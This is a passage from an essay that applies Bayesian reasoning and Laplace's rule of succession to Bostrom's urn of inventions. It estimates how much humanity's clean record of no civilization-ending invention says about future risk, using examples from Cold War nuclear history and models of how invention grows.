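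If 5 of 500 draws were dangerous, the estimate of P is 6/502, or 1.2 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a complete list. The next table shows the chance that civilization would survive all five dangers at different levels of lethality, and the chance of a fatal draw in the next 100 if 1 percent of draws are dangerous.

| Lethality | Chance of surviving all five | Chance of a fatal draw in the next 100 |
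|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% |
| 10% | 59% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 60% |

Surviving five dangerous inventions practically rules out a lethality of 90 percent and favors 10 percent over 50 percent by 19 to 1. But it favors 1 percent over 10 percent by only 1.6 to 1, though the future risk differs almost tenfold between the two. At any lethality up to about 45 percent, civilization would have at least a 5 percent chance of surviving all five.

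With a uniform prior, the average estimate of lethality is 1/7, or about 14 percent. With Jeffreys's prior, it is 1/12, or about 8 percent. The choice of prior matters because there are only five cases.

Multiplying the average estimates of P and lethality under the uniform priors gives the chance that the next draw is fatal:

(k + 1) / ((k + 2)(n + 2))

With 5 dangerous draws in 500, the estimated risk is about 1 in 586. With none it would be 1 in 1,004, and with 50 it would be 1 in 512, so surviving 50 dangerous draws only about doubles the estimated risk compared with having none. More dangerous draws mean that danger is more common, but surviving them all means that it is less often fatal, and in this model the two effects nearly balance.

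That result assumes we start with no idea how lethal the dangerous draws are. If engineers or historians could show that each one had a 50 percent chance of being fatal, a longer list of escapes would be much worse news, because surviving them would no longer lower our estimate of the lethality. With 50 dangers in 500 draws, about 1 draw in 20 would then be fatal.

The model also assumes that all dangerous draws have the same lethality, so the answer depends on which inventions we count as dangerous. If we included many inventions with only a slight chance of destroying civilization, P would rise and the average lethality would fall. If we counted only the most dangerous invention, we would estimate its lethality at 1/3, almost entirely because of the uniform prior.

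### The disputed odds of the Cold War

A better estimate of lethality would have to draw on the details of what happened. Historians know far more about nuclear weapons than about most dangerous inventions, but they still disagree about how close the Cold War came to nuclear war. In a note, Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it, as well as the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the chance of nuclear war was always very low.

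The estimate comes from Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which begins with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between one third and one half, while his national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. Lundgren gave their opinions equal weight, for a prior of 21.3 percent. He then assumed that war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that one would have led to nuclear war half the time. No such provocation happened, which lowers the estimate to 11.5 percent.

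Lundgren treated the other Cold War crises as equal in total to a second Cuban crisis. On the same assumptions, the combined risk from all of them was 14.3 percent. But the Cuban crisis also included smaller provocations that did happen, such as the downing of an American U-2 spy plane. If the danger came from many of these rather than one major provocation, the combined estimate is 19.7 percent.

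Lundgren also considered accidents and false alarms. Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, had listed twenty on the American side and guessed there were about as many on the Soviet side. Lundgren added further incidents and gave more weight to those in which leaders would have had only minutes to decide. He judged that the warning system had really mistaken a false alarm for an attack in only one case. In September 1983, a Soviet system showed five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm without hard evidence that it was one.

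The estimated chance that a false alarm or accident would have started a nuclear war during the Cold War is 34.9 percent with the Petrov incident and 14.6 percent without it. Including that one incident, which depends on how it is classified, more than doubles the estimate. Combining the higher figure with the risk from crises gives a 44.3 percent chance of nuclear war over 44 years, or about 1.3 percent a year. Lundgren's total passes 50 percent when he extends the period to 66 years and includes conventional wars that might have turned nuclear.

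Phillips thought each of the forty mishaps might have had a 1 percent chance of causing a war, or even 10 percent. Forty mishaps are enough to help distinguish between these estimates. At 1 percent each, the chance of getting through all forty without a war was 67 percent, while at 10 percent it was only 1.5 percent. The absence of war was therefore about 45 times as likely at the lower figure.

Accident records from industry also suggest a low figure. According to *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses in the field of global risks*, industries have between 100 and 3,000 near misses for every accident, depending on the industry and on what counts as a near miss. If nuclear weapons are similar, several dozen near misses without a war would be unsurprising. They may not be similar, because the people who decide how to respond to a missile warning are not much like factory operators.

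However, these forty mishaps all involve the same ball, nuclear weapons, so the Cold War is closer to one observation than to forty when we estimate how lethal inventions are in general. We can learn something from the mishaps about how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but very little about how lethal an engineered pathogen or the next dangerous invention would be.

Sandberg suspects that survivors may underestimate even the danger of nuclear war. In his model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension until a war ends the process. In worlds that have avoided war, tension appears to have eased more often than the true odds would suggest, especially in the distant past. But Thomas's answer applies here too. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so once we know how often tension rose and fell, we don't need a further correction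 for survival. Nobody can observe a serious crisis leading to a war that leaves no observers, but each crisis that ended peacefully is evidence against that step being very likely.

A peaceful record should lower our estimate of a risk more if we were less sure of that estimate to begin with. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts with a 25 percent chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war and a 4 percent chance of an equally serious crisis each year, which makes the risk of war 1 percent a year. After 62 years of peace, someone who thought the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 5 percent should lower their average estimate to about 0.64 percent, while someone who was nearly certain of 1 percent should lower it only to 0.99 percent.

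Sandberg also applies a uniform prior to 70 years without nuclear war. This gives an average risk of 1.4 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.07 to 4.1 percent. Expert estimates vary even more. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes a 2005 survey in which 79 experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world in the next ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

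The lethality of nuclear weapons depends on both the chance of war and the chance that civilization would not survive it. Scouras thinks a nuclear war could kill billions and set civilization back by centuries, but sees no credible scenario in which humanity fails to recover. If he is right, the weapons' lethality, measured by extinction, was close to zero even if war was likely. Sandberg is less confident, because smoke from burning cities could prevent farming around the world for nearly a decade, and the few survivors would then be more vulnerable to other causes of extinction.

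Bostrom's lower standard requires only the death of 15 percent of humanity. Suppose that half of all possible nuclear wars between the superpowers would have been that bad. Lundgren's 44 percent chance of war would then make the lethality 22 percent, while a 1 percent chance of war would make it 0.5 percent. The chance of surviving five similar dangers would be only 29 percent at the higher lethality, but 98 percent at the lower one.

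### Harm that appears late

Nuclear weapons still exist, so they could still turn out to be a black ball. If Lundgren's Cold War rate of 1.3 percent a year continued, the chance of nuclear war over the next century would be 73 percent, though the rate might fall.

Other inventions might do their damage after a long delay, even if nobody uses them to cause harm. In one of Bostrom's versions of "worse global warming", greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise abruptly. During the buildup, people would count the technologies responsible as safe draws.

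The delay matters more when invention is speeding up, because a large part of the record is then recent. If the number of inventions each year grows by 3 percent, and has done so for a long time, the fraction of all draws made in the last 30 years is

1 − 1/1.03^30 = 59 percent

If black balls take 30 years to show their color, more than half of all the inventions people have ever drawn are too recent to count as safe. With a delay of 10 years the fraction is 26 percent, and with 60 years it is 83 percent. These fractions stay the same as long as the growth continues, because people add enough new inventions each year to offset those that become old enough to count as safe.

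Only 206 of 500 safe draws would then have lasted long enough to count. The upper limit on the share of black balls, at 95 percent confidence, would rise from 0.6 to about 1.5 percent. In the two-urn example, where the chance of a black ball per draw was 0.1 percent for one urn and 1 percent for the other, the odds for the safer urn would fall from 92:1 to about 6.5:1.

More worryingly, someone may already have drawn a black ball. The chance of at least one among the 294 recent draws is 25 percent with the safer urn and 95 percent with the riskier one, or about 35 percent when weighted by the new odds. Laplace's rule gives 59 percent, based on 206 draws that have passed the test and 294 that have not. Ending all research today would not reduce this risk, though people might still notice the danger in time to stop using the invention.

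This calculation assumes that every black ball acts slowly, but many of Bostrom's examples would not. An easy way to make nuclear explosions, for example, would probably cause destruction soon after people learned of it. If only one black ball in ten had a 30-year delay, the 500 draws would count as about 471 fully tested ones, and the clean record would be only slightly weaker evidence.

People can also learn something about an invention without waiting 30 years. Bostrom notes that the atmosphere held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, compared with about 410 when he was writing. If the climate were several times more sensitive to the gas than it appears to be, complex life would probably have struggled to evolve. The distant past offers no such evidence about chlorofluorocarbons, because hardly any existed before people began making them. Governments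 phased them out because they damaged the ozone layer, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases. Bostrom suggests that if industry had needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate had been severe but delayed, they might have been a real case of worse global warming.

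## When inventions are not drawn in random order

Because some harms appear slowly, the newest inventions are weaker evidence. They are also unlike the oldest ones. People made many safe draws before anyone could split an atom or edit a gene, and it is not obvious that those draws are evidence about either.

The rule of succession counts every past draw equally because it assumes exchangeability, meaning that a given mix of safe and black draws is equally probable in any order. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion*, call this a "strong and sometimes unrealistic assumption" because it leaves little room for one event to cause another. Taken literally, the assumption is false for inventions, since people build new ones out of old ones.

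The order of the draws can greatly affect how much we can learn from safe ones. Suppose an urn holds at most one black ball, and people have drawn 90 percent of the balls without finding it. If the black ball was equally likely to come out at any point, someone who began with even odds that it exists should now put the probability at about 9 percent. But if it could come out only in the last tenth of the draws, every draw so far would have been safe whether or not it existed, so the probability is still 50 percent.

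Bostrom knew the plain urn was too simple and suggested several changes to make it more realistic. Some greatly affect what we can infer from never having drawn a black ball, and others make surprisingly little difference.

### Black balls deep in the urn

Bostrom pictures the urn as "highly tubular", because people can reach some technologies only after others. For example, nobody expects a society with jet planes to still use flint axes. In *A toy model for technological existential risk*, Harling considered the similar idea that the black balls may lie further down the urn if technology becomes more powerful over time. He was unsure whether this should raise or lower his estimates.

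*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a short history of destructive power that fits this picture. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not drive humanity extinct. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten its existence, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026 bioengineering had made world-changing destruction much cheaper and plausible for smaller groups.

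Suppose there have been 1,000 draws, and only the last 20 were powerful enough that they could have been black. The first 980 would have been safe whatever the urn held, so they aren't evidence about powerful inventions. We should apply the rule of succession with n equal to 20 instead of 1,000.

| | All 1,000 draws could have been black | Only the last 20 could have been |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next powerful draw is black | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 22 |
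| Chance of a black ball in the next 20 powerful draws | 2% | 49% |
| Upper limit on the share of black balls, at 95 percent confidence | 0.3% | 14% |

The 49 percent depends on Laplace's uniform prior. Jeffreys's prior gives 29 percent, and the prior spread evenly over factors of ten gives 4 percent. That 4 percent is still more than 25 times what the same prior would give if all 1,000 draws counted.

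The difference arises because the powerful draws are bunched at the end, not because there are few of them. If the 20 were spread evenly through the record, we would expect about 20 more in the next 1,000 draws. The chance of a black ball among those would again be 49 percent, close to the 50 percent that Laplace's rule gives when applied to all the draws. Leaving out the harmless inventions removes them from both the past and the future, so the ratio of future to past draws hardly changes.

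Nobody knows when inventions became powerful enough to be black, or whether they did so at any one time. The clean record itself favors a late start, so this uncertainty softens the conclusion less than we might hope. With a uniform prior on the share of eligible balls that are black, the chance of 1,000 safe draws is 1/1,001 if all of them could have been black and 1/21 if only the last 20 could. The record therefore favors the late start by 48 to 1. Most of that comes from the weight the uniform prior gives to very common black balls. If we think that about one eligible ball in 1,000 is black, the ratio is only 2.7 to 1. Either way, Harling need not have been unsure about the direction of the effect, because if black balls lie deeper, future draws are more dangerous and past ones are weaker evidence, and both raise the estimate.

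The problem is worse the more recent the powerful draws are. If the number of inventions each year has long grown by 3 percent, about 91 percent of all draws have come since 1945, and 45 percent in the last 20 years. Excluding everything before the atomic bomb would then remove less than a tenth of the record. To lose 98 percent of it, as in the example, we would have to assume that the danger began within the past year, or that nearly all inventions since 1945 were harmless, like the zipper. The second assumption is quite plausible. But if it is right, most future inventions will probably be harmless too, and the risk over the next century depends on whether the powerful ones are becoming more common.

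### Balls joined by string

Bostrom also imagines strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one ball drags others along. This means there have been fewer independent draws than inventions.

Suppose balls come out in strings of ten, each string a single color. A thousand safe draws are then only 100 safe strings, and the upper limit on the share of black balls rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. But the forecast hardly changes, because future balls will also come out in strings. The next 100 draws are ten strings, and the chance that at least one is black is 9.0 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for separate balls. As with Harling's choice of unit, only the ratio of future to past draws matters much.

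Strings matter more when they join balls of different colors. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that people could have had the benefits without the danger, and thinks any sufficiently deep understanding of nature brings both. Gene therapy, for example, requires viruses that can infect human cells and evade the immune system, and someone who learns to control those properties can often make a virus more harmful as easily as more useful. If Nielsen is right, people may be unable to avoid a black ball even when they recognize it, because it is tied to a white one they want.

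### Judging a ball by its texture

In the plain urn, people can't tell anything about a ball's color until they draw it. Bostrom therefore suggests that the balls have textures that give some clue to their colors, so people can leave some of the dangerous ones in the urn.

If they do, the clean record is weaker evidence about what the urn holds. Suppose people recognize and avoid nine black balls in ten. A thousand safe draws still limit the chance of drawing a black ball to about 0.3 percent per draw, but the share of black balls in the urn could be ten times as high. The forecast for the next draws stays the same only as long as people go on avoiding the same kinds of ball. (Whether people have really been this careful is a separate matter, and Bostrom thinks they have mostly been lucky.)

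The balls that people avoid also stay in the urn. If an urn of 1,000 balls holds ten black ones and people carefully draw 900 others, ten of the remaining 100 are black. The chance that a careless draw is black has then risen from 1 percent to 10 percent, even though no one has drawn a black ball.

Experts can also misjudge a ball by its texture. Before the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would contribute nothing. Bostrom and Nielsen both remark that it was lucky the mistake was in the calculation of Castle Bravo's yield and not in the one about the atmosphere.

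Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, accepts that people can often judge a technology's immediate effects but doubts that they can judge its later ones. For example, research into cheaper vaccines might make pathogens easier to produce. A technology that feels dangerous may also turn out to be protective. Controlling the climate has obvious risks, but it could help people survive a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. A civilization that avoided every technology that felt dangerous might leave some of its best defenses in the urn.

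### Many hands

Bostrom asks us to picture a crowd of "scuffling prospectors" reaching into the urn for gold, glory and citations, rather than a single careful hand. More people make more draws, which is why the future came out larger than the past when Harling counted person-years. Having more people draw does not by itself violate exchangeability, since a thousand people drawing at random sample the same urn as one person does.

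Even if every other research group leaves a dangerous-looking ball alone, one group can still draw it. Bostrom notes that when each of many actors has some independent chance of taking a step, the chance that at least one takes it approaches 1 as their number grows. Suppose each group independently has a 1 percent chance of going ahead with an invention that looks dangerous. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with 10 groups, 63 percent with 100, and over 99 percent with 500.

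Having drawn no black balls with 10 groups would therefore be a poor guide to the risk with 100. Even if each group were as cautious as before, a suspicious ball would be more than six times as likely to come out. Bostrom also doubts that scientists are very cautious. He describes their ethos as one in which everyone should extract every ball as fast as possible and show it to the world, and "the possibility of a black ball does not enter into the equation."

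### Black balls that are harder or easier to reach

Depth is an extreme case, in which people cannot reach some balls at all until late in the drawing. More generally, a black ball might be somewhat harder or easier to reach than other balls at every stage.

To model this, suppose that every ordinary ball has the same small chance of coming out in any short period, and that the urn may also hold one black ball whose chance is w times as large. By the time people have drawn a fraction x of the urn, an ordinary ball has had a chance of 1 − x of still being inside. The black ball has been under w times the pressure, so its chance of still being inside is

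(1 − x)^w

This is the likelihood of having drawn no black ball so far if the urn contains one. When w is 1, it reduces to the earlier formula for a single black ball. The table assumes that people have drawn half the urn and that we began with even odds that the urn held a black ball. Its last column gives the chance that someone draws the black ball before three quarters of the urn has been drawn.

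| Ease of reaching the black ball (w) | Likelihood of the clean record | Probability that the black ball exists | Chance that it comes out in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 48% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 11% | 10% |

The easier destructive inventions are to reach, the stronger the evidence from never having drawn a black ball. But the danger in the near future is greatest when a black ball is about as easy to reach as any other, because people would probably have found an easier one already and probably won't find a harder one for a long time.

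The table also assumes that people have drawn half of all possible inventions. If they have drawn only a thousandth, the likelihood is 0.997 even when w is 3, and the record provides almost no evidence about a single black ball. The likelihood would fall to 0.37 only if the black ball were a thousand times as easy to reach as the others.

People seldom stumble on destructive inventions, which is one reason to think they are hard to reach. Nielsen's earlier notes discuss ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes any ordinary water it touches. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion could have produced only a minute fraction of them. This weakens the common argument that ice-nine, if possible, would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen does not think ice-nine is likely, but observes that new weapons usually come from people who understand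 something well enough to search for them. The atomic bomb required a great deal of such understanding, and even Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure it would never go off.

Destructive inventions might also be easier to reach than most. Governments look for them deliberately and spend heavily on them. Bostrom cites an estimate that the Cold War nuclear arms race cost the United States alone $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars. Scientists may find the work attractive, as Freeman Dyson admitted when he spoke of "the glitter of nuclear weapons". And a device that only has to destroy things may need less refinement than one that has to work safely for years.

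But an invention that is hard to discover can still be easy to use, like the fire on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand. A ball like that has a low w, so a long record without black balls is little evidence against it, and nobody could contain it once it was drawn. The record is better evidence about shortcuts in fields that people have already searched thoroughly. Physicists have studied nuclear reactions intensively since the 1930s without reporting a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, which is a good reason to doubt that one exists.

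The worst case is a black ball that was hard to reach in the past but is becoming easy to reach, because people now understand enough to search in the right place. Suppose w was 0.1 while people drew the first half of the urn and is 3 from now on. Given the clean record, the probability that the urn contains a black ball is still 48 percent, and the chance of drawing it in the next quarter of the urn is 42 percent, higher than in any row of the table.

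### Urns that grow

The fraction x is also hard to estimate because inventions make other inventions possible. The biologist Stuart Kauffman called the things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Tria and colleagues illustrate it with a baby learning to talk. Her first word will almost certainly come from a short list, but her hundredth is much harder to guess, because each word she learns makes it possible to learn others.

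*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) turned this idea into a model called the urn with triggering. At the start, the urn holds some number of balls, N₀, each of a different kind. Someone draws a ball at random, records it, and puts it back with ρ extra copies, because people tend to reuse what they have used before. If it is a kind that nobody has drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls of completely new kinds. (Bostrom's balls never go back, so in this model only the first appearance of a kind corresponds to an invention.)

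The pace of invention depends on how ν compares with ρ. If ν is larger, new kinds keep appearing at a steady rate. If ρ is larger, the number of kinds drawn grows roughly as the number of draws raised to the power ν/ρ. With ν at 1 and ρ at 2, for example, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws. Tria and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large collection of books, where the number of different words grew roughly as the 0.44 power of the length of the text. In an urn with a fixed set of kinds, by contrast, nearly every draw is new at first, and then there are no new kinds left to draw.

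Harling's estimates treated invention as proportional to years, people or output. If inventions grow only as the square root of activity, doubling all past activity adds 41 percent to the number of inventions instead of 100 percent. Laplace's rule then gives a 29 percent chance of a black ball during the doubling, instead of 50 percent.

Invention slows much more in an older model by Fred Hoppe, which Marengo and Zeppini apply to technology in *The arrival of the new*. Hoppe's urn contains a special ball that adds a new kind whenever someone draws it. Marengo and Zeppini call it a black ball, but it does not represent catastrophe. If that ball has weight θ and the others have weight 1, the chance of something new on draw n is θ/(θ + n − 1). With θ at 1, that is 1 in 1,000 on the thousandth draw. Marengo and Zeppini think this is too pessimistic about innovation, so in their version each successful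 new kind adds another special ball. Their simulations show bursts of invention separated by quieter periods, which suggests that a lull in dangerous inventions could be a poor guide to the next burst.

Growth does not by itself violate exchangeability. Tria and colleagues show that the urn with triggering becomes exchangeable if the number of copies is adjusted so that every draw adds the same number of balls, whether or not the ball drawn is of a new kind. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) also uses this version and identifies it with a standard statistical model, the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process. In that process, the chance that the next draw is new rises with the number of new kinds drawn so far. These models describe how often new kinds appear but not how dangerous they are, so the depth problem still arises if later kinds are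 more likely to be black.

When the urn grows, each draw can leave more undiscovered inventions within reach than before. Suppose the urn starts with 100 kinds of invention and each invention adds three more. After 1,000 inventions, the urn has held 3,100 kinds, of which 2,100 are still undiscovered. If each kind has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being black, the chance that at least one undiscovered kind is black has risen from 1 percent to 19 percent, even though every draw was safe.

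In this example the fraction drawn rises toward a third but never reaches it. The fraction would shrink if each invention opened up more possibilities than the last, as would happen if people made new inventions by combining pairs of old ones. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500, so the number of inventions falls from 22 percent of the number of possible pairs to 0.2 percent.

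The danger may also come from pairs of inventions, because discoveries that are only moderately worrying on their own can combine into something much worse. A second thousand inventions would add three times as many pairs as the first thousand contained. If we treat each pair as a draw, Laplace's rule gives a 75 percent chance of a fatal combination during the second thousand, compared with 50 percent if we count single inventions. The 75 percent estimate is rough, since pairs that share an invention are not independent.

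Someone could object that all possible inventions were in the urn from the beginning, and that "adding" a ball just means bringing it within reach. Counted that way, the fraction drawn can never fall, and a growing urn is the same as a tubular one. But then the x in the formula for a single black ball must be the fraction of all possible inventions that people have already made, which may be tiny even if they have made most of the reachable ones.

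### Whether protection arrives in time

These changes have so far mostly made the clean record less reassuring, but people also draw protective inventions. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, the physicist David Deutsch argued that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, so the probability calculation implicit in the urn is a mistake. He considers fundamental knowledge especially valuable because it can protect people from dangers they don't yet know about.

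If Deutsch is right, humanity made its safe draws under more dangerous conditions than it faces now, so the present risk is lower than the formulas suggest. For example, if the share of black balls is now half its average over 1,000 safe draws, the upper limit on its present value is about 0.15 percent instead of 0.3 percent. But his claim does not hold for every invention, since some harmless-looking ones, like Bostrom's submarine tracker, would make existing weapons more dangerous. Deutsch also points out that many past civilizations fell because they lacked a little more knowledge, for instance about hygiene or irrigation, while none was destroyed by too much scientific knowledge. This is good evidence that ignorance is dangerous, but weaker evidence that knowledge is safe, because those civilizations could reach only the balls at the top of the urn.

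In Tabarrok's more precise version of the argument, every black ball has at least one antidote among the white balls. If the urn holds only one black ball and one antidote, someone who draws them one at a time has a 50 percent chance of drawing the antidote first, while someone who draws both at once is safe. Tabarrok concludes that when antidotes exist, drawing with more hands reduces the risk, because a black ball and its antidote are more likely to come out together.

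The effect is very small in a large urn. If a million balls include one black ball and one antidote, and people draw 1,000 at a time, the chance that the antidote arrives in time rises from 50 percent to 50.05 percent. If the order is random, having one antidote for every danger is not enough. With ten black balls and one antidote for each, the chance that every black ball comes after an antidote to it is 1 in 1,024. With nine antidotes for each, the chance is 35 percent. Tabarrok argues that antidotes must be plentiful because white balls vastly outnumber black ones, but most white balls, such as the zipper, are not antidotes to a serious danger.

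People may be able to improve on a random order. Bostrom calls for "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other risks. This is worth doing even if every possible technology is bound to arrive eventually, since a defense is more useful if it comes before the weapon. The principle implies that researchers should avoid work on bioweapons and on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks.

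If a defense can't come first, shortening the wait for it still helps. Suppose a new technology carries a 1 percent risk of devastation each month until someone develops a defense. The total risk is 11.4 percent if the defense arrives twelve months after the technology, and 10.5 percent if it arrives eleven months after. Bostrom uses this sort of case to argue that delaying a dangerous discovery by even one month could matter, against scientists who say that somebody else will make the discovery if they don't.

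Tabarrok would rather speed everything up. If a black ball comes out 20 years before its antidote, doubling the pace of invention cuts the gap to 10 years. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the total risk over the gap falls from 18 percent to 10 percent. This works only if the defense speeds up along with the weapon. Nielsen doubts that it would, because many defenses depend on slow institutions. The United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, much of it on materials, building codes and alarms that took a long time to put in place, whereas anyone can start a fire in seconds. Nielsen worries that advanced AI could uncover new threats ten or a hundred times faster without making institutions any quicker. More threats would then arrive before their remedies were in place, even if laboratories discovered both at the same rate.

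Deliberately steering invention is also difficult, as laser enrichment of uranium shows. Bostrom thinks slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for an easier route to bomb material. Tabarrok replies that a ban would most likely be obeyed by companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want the method for power stations, while states such as North Korea and Iran would carry on. A poorly designed rule could also delay protective inventions along with dangerous ones.

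All of this assumes that an effective defense exists somewhere in the urn. Tabarrok assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, and that the danger lies only in getting there. Bostrom leaves open that destruction might keep its advantage over defense even then, in which case a better order of invention could delay devastation but not prevent it.

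## Luck, care or few black balls as explanations of the record

Humanity has drawn no black ball so far. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" and have not been "particularly careful or wise" about technology. This contrast between luck and care leaves out a third explanation, that black balls are very rare or do not exist. If so, even a careless civilization would need hardly any luck to avoid them.

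"Lucky" can also mean two things. Suppose a woman drives home and then discovers that her brakes had failed before she set out. She was lucky not to need them, and she would be foolish to drive back. If instead she had never had the brakes checked, and a mechanic now finds that they work perfectly, she may still call herself lucky, but the drive home was not dangerous and the drive back will not be either.

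If the urn is full of black balls and people have missed them by luck, humanity is like the driver with failed brakes. If the urn holds almost no black balls, but for all anyone knew could have been full of them, humanity is like the driver whose brakes were sound. Only the first case is a reason to worry about the next draw.

### How much luck the record requires

A long run of narrow escapes is improbable, so 500 safe draws favored the safer of two urns by 92 to 1. But how strongly the record counts against a dangerous urn depends on how much luck it would have taken to draw no black balls from it. Suppose someone is at first 80 percent sure that the urn is dangerous, and thinks that if it isn't, it holds practically no black balls.

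| Chance of a clean record from the dangerous urn | Probability that the urn is dangerous, given the record | Chance of a black ball in as many draws again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 29% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If Bostrom means that humanity avoided a black ball against odds of a thousand to one, he needs other, very strong evidence. If he means that it had a one in four chance of avoiding one, the record is only weak evidence against him, and the future is still dangerous.

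In an appendix to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok estimates how much luck humanity would have needed to avoid catastrophe at various levels of risk. Tabarrok uses a minimum of 220 million draws, based on at least 100 million patents and 120 million academic papers, and a high estimate of a billion. If every 100,000 draws had carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 220 million would have been about 1 in 4 billion. A clean record would have been more likely than not only if the risk per 100,000 draws was below about 0.03 percent, or 0.007 percent for a billion draws.

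Even the lower figure, a risk of 0.007 percent per 100,000 inventions, could be alarming later on. Tabarrok supposes that people might be making 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now, three times as many as in all of history so far. At this risk, the chance of getting through history so far was about one half, so the chance of getting through one such year would be one half cubed, or about 12 percent.

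Tabarrok was unsure how to reconcile this with the fact that anyone alive by then would have seen many billions more safe draws, and so would have a lower upper bound on the risk. The two are consistent, because a risk of 0.007 percent is compatible with today's record. People who faced that risk would almost certainly not survive until then, so surviving that long would practically rule it out.

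### Whether care could explain it

Care would explain the record if people had been very good at recognizing black balls and leaving them alone. In 500 careless draws from an urn with a 1 percent share of black balls, we would expect five black ones. To have an even chance of drawing none, people would have had to avoid about 86 percent of them, or roughly four inventions that someone foresaw and everyone chose not to make.

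The history of nuclear fission suggests how hard it is to leave a dangerous invention in the urn on purpose. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. After news of fission came out in January 1939, three other physicists independently had the same idea within about a week. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to hold back a measurement that might have helped Germany, but a French team published its results on the chain reaction that spring, and Germany soon began a secret nuclear project. Many of the scientists who later joined the American and British projects wanted to get the bomb before Germany did, so they were not trying to leave it in the urn.

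More recently, some scientists tried to restrict the publication of research on avian flu, and Bostrom thinks the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results. He considers such attempts mostly half-hearted and ineffectual, though he adds that a successful one might leave no public trace. That is possible, but care could explain the record only if several discoveries had been kept secret and nobody else had made them, so Bostrom seems right that care explains little.

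### Easy nukes

Bostrom's best-known support for the luck explanation is a thought experiment about Szilard. In September 1933 Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine". This annoyed him into thinking about how to get it. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also realized that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation would have spread the secret. Governments might have closed physics departments or confiscated batteries, but Bostrom expects that people would still have destroyed many cities. He concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

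Nuclear weapons turned out to be very hard to build, which nobody could have known in 1933. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and separating it from the rest took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb. At its peak the program employed about one American in a thousand.

But physicists were lucky only in the sense that a danger they could not have ruled out turned out not to exist. A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery was just as impossible in 1933 as it is now. Physicists understood so little at the time that when Fermi's team split uranium nuclei in 1934, it thought it had made new, heavier elements. Four years passed before anyone worked out what had happened.

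To go further and say that nature could easily have been otherwise, we would need some idea of how the laws of physics might have varied, and nobody has a good way to assign probabilities to that. There was also some evidence against very easy nukes even then. People had been passing currents through metal inside glass for decades, in light bulbs, without destroying any cities. (Bostrom means his recipe only as a stand-in for some simple method, and people had tried very few of the possible arrangements of common materials.)

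Real bombs could have been easier to build without any change in the laws of nature. During the war, American and Soviet teams tried to separate uranium with centrifuges and gave up. Small teams later made centrifuges work using engineering techniques that already existed, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams could have succeeded if they had rethought their basic design. An earlier success would still not have put bombs within reach of ordinary people, but it is a more realistic example of how things could have gone worse.

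More examples like easy nukes would not necessarily strengthen Bostrom's case. Suppose that before each of ten discoveries, a well-informed person would have seen a 10 percent chance that it would make mass destruction easy. The chance that all ten turn out harmless is 35 percent, so that outcome would not be very surprising. With fifty such discoveries the chance is 0.5 percent, and if all fifty turned out harmless, it would be more reasonable to conclude that well-informed people had been overestimating the danger.

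### The burning atmosphere and Castle Bravo

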